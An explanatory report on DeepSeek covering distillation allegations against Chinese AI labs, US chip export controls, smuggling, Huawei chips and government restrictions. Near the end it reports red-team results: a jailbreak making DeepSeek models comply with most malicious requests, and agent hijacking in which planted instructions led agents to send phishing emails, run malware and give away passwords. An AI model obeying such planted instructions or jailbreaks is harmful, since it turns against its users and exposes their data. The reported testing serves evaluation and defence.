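Distillation gives a rival only a sample of a model's answers to learn from, not the complete model it would get by stealing the weights. It is not illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. It can still break a contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a programmer in Hangzhou who used it to fix ordinary software would be in breach without distilling anything.

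Press and policy writers blurred these differences. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", although the statement it quoted mentions only terms of service and regional restrictions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used the word "stole" for OpenAI's allegation in its title *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners "cracking into" American networks, but the White House memo it was reporting on concerned distillation, which requires no break-in.

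### The first allegations, in January 2025

On 28 January 2025, the day after the sell-off, David Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. He didn't describe the evidence. The next day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen individuals extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The API is the interface that lets paying developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. According to the report, the researchers believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI.

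OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models." It also told the *Financial Times* that it had found evidence of distillation, but Data Center Dynamics noted that the company had provided no proof.

The timing fits the allegation, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek finished V3 and R1 over the following months. But a possible link to DeepSeek is weak evidence that DeepSeek was involved, and heavy use of an API doesn't show what the user did with the answers. For example, DeepSeek later used GPT-4o to grade R1's answers in safety tests, which is not distillation.

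404 Media ran a headline mocking OpenAI for complaining about the loss of data it had taken from everyone else. The point about fairness is reasonable, but it is irrelevant to where R1's abilities came from.

### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's figures

OpenAI made more specific claims on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which had published a critical report on DeepSeek the year before. OpenAI wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, sending requests through third parties that hid their origin. According to The News, OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation.

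The memo's claim is much stronger than the one from January 2025 because it identifies both the people and the purpose. However, Bloomberg's report on the memo, carried by Taipei Times (2026), described the activity as an effort to train R1's successor. The memo therefore makes earlier copying more plausible but does not establish it.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000, or about 0.9% of the total. News reports nonetheless often listed DeepSeek first.

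Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The requests targeted Claude's reasoning on many kinds of task, and some tried to get it to write out the steps behind an answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria and write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

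Whether 150,000 exchanges is a lot depends on the stage of training. Even at a generous 5,000 tokens each, they would total 750 million tokens, or about 0.005% of the text in V3's pre-training, so they could not have replaced that stage. But developers use far fewer examples in later training. DeepSeek used 800,000 to train R1 before its last round of reinforcement learning, and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only 10,750 for an entire project. So 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could have made a noticeable difference to a model.

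Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's activity took place or which model benefited. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competed with these companies and supported export controls. It argued that observers had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls didn't work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Its account data are good evidence of improper access, but they don't measure how much the Chinese models gained.

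By April, some people in Washington treated the matter as settled. In written testimony to the House committee, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. This went well beyond anything OpenAI or Anthropic had made public.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek did not respond when Bloomberg and Reuters asked about the allegations. It gave its fullest answer during *Nature*'s peer review of its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, when its researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. In the paper, they say the pre-training data was only ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they did not intentionally add outputs from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training.

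Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But other groups' attempts to replicate the method had convinced him that it was probably good enough without those examples. Huan Sun, who was not a reviewer, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication."

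DeepSeek's denial is credible but fairly narrow. It covers pre-training and reasoning examples, but not the examples of writing and conversation that DeepSeek used to finish training V3 and partly reused for R1. If DeepSeek did train on answers from American models, they are more likely to be among those examples than among the mathematics ones. Nobody outside the company can check the denial, because DeepSeek has not released the training data.

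### How much copying could explain

Copying does little to explain the low cost that alarmed investors. The $5.576 million figure for V3 covers only chip time, and training on a token takes the same computation whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Good examples from a stronger model could have saved DeepSeek some experiments and human labor, but the figure excludes both.

The main evidence that R1's reasoning was not copied is that DeepSeek's method, which rewards correct final answers, also worked on an Alibaba model older than o1. The gain held up on AIME 2025, where the model scored 18.1% after training with DeepSeek's method, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's own version. That contest took place after o1 and R1 came out, so the Alibaba model could not have memorized its problems.

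OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so a developer could collect its final answers but not long chains of steps like those R1 writes. The answers could still be used to train other models. In November 2024 the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the result to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They published this openly, which suggests that they saw it as normal research, but they also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

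DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a model can learn from another model's visible reasoning. After training on R1's outputs, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME 2024 math competition, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0% and GPT-4o at 9.3%. But it scored only 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, against 65.0% for Claude. A model trained on another's outputs can therefore beat a much better model on one benchmark while remaining far behind it on another.

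### Why imitation may fail on long tasks

Taboga gives a more general reason to doubt that copying can produce a frontier model. A model trained to imitate another model learns only from situations the other model encountered. Once it makes a mistake, it may face a situation its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning is trained on its own attempts, including its mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them.

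Suppose the student has a probability ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a task of T steps,

probability of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε is 1%, the student leaves the path at some point in about 10% of ten-step tasks, but in about 87% of 200-step tasks. An error rate that hardly matters for a short question can therefore ruin a long task, such as writing and testing a program.

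The formula gives the chance of a departure, but a model can depart and still succeed. DeepSeek's distilled models are a good example of this for reasoning in text. R1 used an average of almost 8,800 tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics contests, and the distilled models learned to write such long chains of reasoning by imitation alone. The best of them still came fairly close to R1's score on AIME. R1's written reasoning often includes checking and starting over, so the distilled models had examples of recovery to copy. Recovery is probably harder for an agent, whose mistakes can change files or send messages.

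A developer can also use a stronger model without imitating it. If Claude grades a student model's attempts or supplies new practice problems, the student still learns from its own mistakes, so Taboga's argument doesn't apply. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

Taboga concedes that distillation may bring a model close to the frontier on benchmarks, which are what markets observe. The White House took much the same view in 2026. It warned that copied products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, and said they would lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner. The scores that made R1 famous were mostly for short, checkable problems, so Taboga's argument is more useful for judging the Chinese agents of 2026 than for ruling out copying in R1.

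### What American companies and the government did in 2026

Anthropic responded to its findings by building systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, checking some types of customers more strictly and sharing information with other companies. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes technical safeguards that Anthropic added in October, which limit how users can alter earlier parts of a conversation and separate its older models from its newer ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also exchanged information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, uncertainty about antitrust law limited what these competitors felt able to share.

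On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of companies that extract capabilities from American models and would allow the president to impose sanctions on them. The next day Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable, but he announced no penalties. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

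American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reported. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued an advisory that named DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also reported the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. As of mid-October, Washington had not responded to the alleged distillation by putting any of the developers on the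 Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations.

Officials and developers still disagreed about how much distillation mattered. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's article, which favors strong action against the Chinese companies, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any of them.

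The companies' safeguards have since provided a rough test, because a developer that depends on distillation should slow down when it becomes harder. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that outputs from American models had become important to at least one leading Chinese developer. But the claim comes from a single anonymous source, and Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. The delay is also weak evidence about R1, which a different company had built almost two years earlier.

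## Export controls and what DeepSeek was taken to prove

Anthropic also took a side in an older argument about chips when it published its figures on distillation in February 2026. In the week of the sell-off, some people had concluded from R1 that the American export controls did not work, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. Others replied that DeepSeek had used chips bought before the controls took hold, and that the controls would hurt more each year. The second group better explained where DeepSeek's chips came from, but its prediction that China would fall further behind has not come true so far.

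### The case that the controls had failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argues that companies with plenty of computing power feel little pressure to use it efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers could not rely on having large numbers of the most advanced chips, so they looked for cheaper ways to train models. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Chinese companies could also get around the controls by buying chips on the black market or using chips in other countries without owning them.

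John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the narrower claim, as CSET summarized it, that limited computing power "likely catalysed some of these innovations."

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and that Chinese developers would use domestic chips if they couldn't buy Nvidia's. A week later he told investors that America would win if models like DeepSeek's and Alibaba's ran best on American hardware. He had a lot of money at stake, since Nvidia had just reported $17 billion of annual revenue from Chinese customers.

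The claim that DeepSeek could get all the chips it wanted is hard to reconcile with the claim that scarcity made it efficient, because scarcity would mean the controls were restricting its supply.

### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose company competed with DeepSeek, had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks before the sell-off. Within days of it, the chief executive argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important.

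Amodei's main point was that companies would use a saving to train a better model rather than to spend less, because he thought ability was worth so much more than the money saved. In his illustration, a model costing $1 million to train can do 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If someone then found a method that halved the computing needed, a company could reach 40% for $5 million, or keep spending $10 million and, on the same curve, reach about 46%. Efficient methods would therefore help most where there were the most chips.

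He also said V3's cost was unsurprising. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three or four times cheaper to train by then. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about two on the same curve. Together, these would make an eightfold saving normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, consistent with his statement that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". But the factor of two is his own judgment of a competitor's model.

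Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while. That temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. If China could get the chips, he feared it would devote more of its talent and industry to military uses and might pull ahead. He said the aim of export controls was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

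Amodei thought several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because everyone was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true." Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026. The lead may be longer than that, and distillation may have helped to narrow it, but there is no sign of the widening gap that Amodei expected.

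### Chips bought before and between the rules

The fullest history of DeepSeek's chips is in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in March 2025. The October 2022 rule blocked only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections to other chips. Officials assumed that Chinese buyers would have to settle for the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that the rule allowed.

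The US officials who wrote the export controls didn't know that Nvidia builds small electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off a defective part and still sell the chip. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to lower their connection speed without reducing their processing power, and could then legally sell them to China as the A800. Making the H800 took some redesign as well.

Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the intervening year, though that figure includes some chips with little use in AI. The new rule took effect on 17 November, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the government told Nvidia to stop the affected sales as of 23 October.

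DeepSeek's known chips fit this timeline. High-Flyer bought its A100s before there were any controls, Nvidia could legally sell H800s between the two rules, and the H20 was still legal when R1 came out. Only the H100s that some analysts believed DeepSeek had would have been illegal, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied with the rules. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) likewise concluded that DeepSeek had taken advantage of gaps and delays in the controls.

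Lennart Heim, who led research on computing power at RAND, thought it was too early to call the controls ineffective. In January 2025, he and Sihao Huang wrote that China was still running data centers with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centers with hundreds of thousands. They argued that the real test would come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand those data centers.

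RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Heim and Ashley Lin, considers what would have happened if the government had acted sooner. DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing power than the H100. If computing power were the only limit, V3's 55-day training run would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s. The actual delay would probably have been shorter, because the run used less than a quarter of the H800's theoretical speed and the H20 exchanges data faster.

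Heim and Huang also thought controls could do little to stop any one training run but could hold back a whole industry. AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to serve users, and they also need it for experiments and generating training data.

Liang agreed that chips were his main problem, saying in the July 2024 interview that he had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Both CSIS and Heim and Huang also cite his guess that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power for the same result. They treat it as a measure of the chip shortage, and CSIS attributes the extra computing power to the H800's weakness. Both misread Liang, who was talking about weaker training methods and less efficient use of data, which better chips would not have fixed.

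### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

DeepSeek did some of its engineering because of the controls, especially the work to get around the H800's slow connections. That work mostly recovered speed lost to the controls, and a developer with H100s would have needed to do less of it. DeepSeek's compressed attention and mixture-of-experts design, however, save computation on any chip.

Allen disputed the idea that scarcity had helped, arguing that every leading AI company was already trying to be efficient and that High-Flyer had done so for its trading business before the controls existed. RAND's figures for the long-term trend support this. The computing needed for a given result has halved about every eight months, which is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year. If the controls had greatly accelerated Chinese research, V3 should have been far ahead of that trend, but it was on the trend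 or moderately ahead.

RAND also argued that if scarcity led to better research, startups with few chips would be leading AI. This argument is convincing against the strong version of the claim but less so against the modest version, because DeepSeek overtook ByteDance and Alibaba, which had much more money.

Allen also argued that without the controls China might already have been ahead, since it was close to the United States in research and data center spending before 2022. He added that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so most of those it couldn't sell to China went to American customers. The second argument is easier to defend, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

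### What evidence would settle it

DeepSeek's purchase records would show how many chips it had, when it bought them and from whom, but outsiders can't work this out from the models. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. By its calculations, DeepSeek's methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on H800s, but it is hard to prove which hardware produced a given result.

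The two sides also made different predictions. If the controls take effect with a delay, then from about 2025 Chinese models should fall further behind, and Chinese companies should struggle to serve their users and try hard to get Nvidia chips. If scarcity helps, Chinese developers should become efficient faster than American ones, keep pace, and move to domestic chips without losing much.

The evidence so far is split. Chinese models have kept pace or gained ground, which counts against the delay argument, although distillation and smuggling could hide the effect of the controls. Chinese companies' trouble serving users suggests that the controls do have an effect. Moonshot ran short of computing power to serve its customers in July 2026, the same month its new model worried Washington. DeepSeek's service also broke down after R1's release. The company blamed attacks, but Allen thought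 a lack of computing power was far more likely.

A chip shortage alone is weak evidence of the effect of export controls, because any company with a popular model can run short. OpenAI had to limit access to GPT-4.5 in early 2025 for lack of chips, though no export rule applied to it. Chinese companies, however, are less able to fix a shortage by buying more chips. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) gave probably the fairest assessment, that limited computing power had driven DeepSeek to innovate but was also holding it back.

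### How the rules changed

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Role of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sales of the A800 and H800 to China end | Closing gaps in the 2022 rule | None; it had not yet released a model |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for advanced chips | Smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centers | None; the rule came out a week before R1 |
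| April 2025 | The H20 needs a license | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Members of Congress and analysts had cited it |
| May 2025 | The government stops enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Burden on companies and friction with allies | Not a stated reason |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 | Trade talks, and keeping Chinese developers on American chips | Huang had cited it in favor of sales |
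| January 2026 | The H200 becomes eligible for case-by-case licenses | American leadership in AI | Not a stated reason |
| November 2026 | Foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies face new limits | Remote access to advanced chips | Not a stated reason |

DeepSeek probably mattered most in the decision to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. In the week of the sell-off, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting the chip, citing DeepSeek. Amodei and RAND also wanted it restricted. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked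 the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare earths. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the export controls, then replaced a presumption of denial with individual review. China may receive at most half as many units as American customers have received, sales must not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory must test the chips. The first two conditions address Allen's worry that chips for China would come at American customers' expense.

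The H200 matches the H100 in processing power and has more memory, so it is a better chip than the H800. Allen and RAND had treated the ban on the H800 as correcting a mistake, but two years later the government was prepared to license a stronger chip. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet Nvidia's forecast in November 2026 assumed no sales of data center processors to China.

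### Smuggled and rented chips

Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but his industry sources said it was well under way by early 2024. That year journalists at The Information spoke to people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of over $100 million in sales to China. Together that is over $800 million, enough to buy about 27,000 H100s at roughly $30,000 each. Amodei accepted that the controls could not stop a trade of that size, but he thought a $10 billion trade would be hard to hide and a $100 billion one much harder.

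In early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to oversee all American exports with military uses. The Foundation for American Innovation, which took R1 as a reason for stronger controls, wanted the bureau to be able to check where chips are and reward people who report violations.

More recent claims are larger. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model in Inner Mongolia on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation. In November, Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal involving an associate at the company Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. At most part of that would count as smuggling,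 but the total exceeds the level that Amodei thought hard to hide.

A Chinese company could rent advanced chips in Malaysia, for example, without smuggling them into China. On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses to buy such chips, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules. The controls still largely did not cover customers who only rented chips.

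The rule of 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an attempt to reach them. It applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States that provide a lot of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) links the rule to fears that Huang's departure had heightened. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but a 132-page regulation takes more than a week to write, so work on it must have begun earlier.

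A data center needs a license if it provides these companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 or H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have been far over the limit. But 760 such chips could do the same training in about five months, and R1's reinforcement learning used only 512. The limit should stop Chinese companies from renting a frontier-sized cluster in one place, but it would not have prevented a model like R1. Data centers already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

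### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek-V4

These rules would matter little if Chinese companies had good enough chips of their own, which Allen considered a greater danger than DeepSeek itself. His sources told him that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, deceived by shell companies, had made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, in violation of the controls. Huawei combines two dies to make a 910C, and about three quarters of these pairings succeeded, which would yield around 750,000 chips. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, so the stockpile would be equivalent to about 450,000 H100s for that work.

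Training is harder to move to Huawei's Ascend chips than serving is. DeepSeek judged the chips unattractive for training, and Allen's sources said the company expected Huawei's software to need years of work. But DeepSeek's engineers were unusually well prepared to help with that work, because they had already programmed parts of V3 below the level of CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers depend on.

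In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted much more closely to Huawei's chips. Trivium China thought other Chinese developers could use the published work as a guide to switching from Nvidia. But the adaptation doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips, and the official who spoke to Reuters said it was trained on Nvidia chips.

Liang's remarks to investors, which leaked in late July, also suggest that Huawei had not replaced Nvidia. According to ChinaTalk, his listeners asked most about training on Chinese chips, and he offered only cautious optimism. He would have had a much better answer if DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on Chinese chips. He said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than bigger companies got. He said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek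 bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese alternative.

That remark is the closest thing to an admission that DeepSeek used chips it was not supposed to have, though DeepSeek has never confirmed the minutes. It gives some support to both sides. The controls were leaking, but they mattered enough that China's best-known AI company looked for ways around them when it could have bought Huawei's chips.

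### China's draft controls

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a list of 23 technologies that includes models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the controls should not apply to the published weights of V3 and R1. Open-source releases would have a simpler licensing process.

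The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. The effect of the controls depends largely on how officials treat new open-weight models, because slow licensing could delay releases like the one that made DeepSeek famous. Western observers in 2023 put China two or three years behind, and few of them would have expected it to have AI worth withholding.

### The race argument in the debate over regulation

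People also used R1 to argue about whether governments should regulate AI or slow it down. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing," and asked for protection from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures and for continued freedom to train on copyrighted material. Brookings recommended "an innovation-friendly AI regulatory climate" as a better way to stay ahead than restricting chips. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also cited competition with China, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

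R1 was good evidence that the American lead was small, but not that regulation was the reason. DeepSeek caught up despite Chinese rules that require companies to register chatbots and censor their answers.

Amodei's version of the race argument was compatible with more caution. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, he wrote that chip controls could give the United States a lead, and that it could use some of that lead to understand its models before building stronger ones. The argument depends on the size of the lead, since even a short pause would use up a lead of only weeks or a few months.

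Others thought a close race was the danger. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian in the week of the sell-off that a developer far ahead can be careful, but may pay less attention to safety if a rival is close behind. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo had called for cooperation between the US and China the day after R1's release, in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025).

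Since R1, people who want to slow AI have more need of an agreement between the United States and China, because an American pause would no longer stop the most advanced work. R1 may also have made an agreement slightly more feasible, because a country that is far behind has little reason to accept a freeze. But the two governments would have to check on each other, probably by counting chips, and inspectors would find a cluster the size of V3's much harder to detect than one with 200,000 chips.

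## Restrictions on DeepSeek and the American turn to open-weight models

Export controls limit what DeepSeek can buy. Around the time of the sell-off, governments also began to restrict who could use its products, starting with their own employees. Meanwhile, American companies and officials decided that the United States should release more open-weight models. These two responses conflicted, because arguing for American open-weight models meant defending the public release of weights, which had made DeepSeek's models hard to restrict.

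### Bans on government devices

On 24 January 2025, three days before the sell-off, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek. Other governments and agencies followed within weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Government or agency | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | The data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| 31 January | Texas | The governor bans the app from state government devices |
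| 31 January | NASA | The agency blocks DeepSeek on its devices and networks |
| 31 January | Taiwan | The digital ministry tells government bodies not to use DeepSeek |
| 4 February | Australia | The government orders the removal of DeepSeek from its devices |
| 10–11 February | New York and Virginia | The governors ban the app from state government devices |
| 15 February | South Korea | The privacy regulator has new downloads suspended |
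| March | US Commerce Department | Several bureaus tell staff to keep DeepSeek off government devices |

Most of these rules covered only government equipment, so an official in Texas could still use the app on a personal phone. Italy and South Korea went further because their regulators were enforcing privacy law for the whole public. South Koreans could download the app again in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

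In Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in early February. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed a much broader bill that would have banned imports of Chinese AI and might have made downloading R1 a crime. Neither bill passed that year, but the annual defense law of December 2025 required the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems.

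The House Select Committee on China made the fullest case for restrictions in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025. It recommended that the federal government stop buying Chinese AI models and keep them off its devices. Apart from its claims about chips and distillation, the committee was mainly concerned with data and censorship. Other officials worried more about weak safeguards and military use.

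### The evidence for each concern

The evidence about data is the strongest. DeepSeek itself said it collected chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and stored them in China, where the law can force companies to share data with the authorities. The committee also cited researchers at Feroot Security, who had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that the United States had barred from operating in the country in 2019. But the committee conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data went to China Mobile.

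South Korea's privacy regulator produced firmer evidence in April 2025, when it reported that the app had sent prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without users' consent. In January the security firm Wiz had found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing chat histories. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. The exposure was due to carelessness rather than espionage. Together, these findings show that the Chinese government could probably read Americans' chats, though not that it has done so. That possibility is enough reason to keep the app off officials' phones.

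The committee cited a report that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics. A filter in the online service removes answers, and the model's training makes it evade some questions or repeat official positions. A company that runs the model itself avoids the filter but not the effects of training, though it can reduce them with more training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

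The committee concluded that people must assume DeepSeek's outputs serve "Beijing's strategic interests". That seems too broad for tasks such as solving an equation or summarizing an invoice, but political training may also affect answers to non-political questions. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 normally wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of tests. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek intended this, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the official line.

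The best evidence on safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, summarizes a comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

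CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

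The 94% figure is close to DeepSeek's own result for R1 without its external filter, so CAISI probably tested the model without that filter. This is the right test for a company that downloads the weights, but it overstates the danger for people who use DeepSeek's own service. The other two security results are harder to interpret, because "12 times" and "four times" could describe large or small differences in absolute terms.

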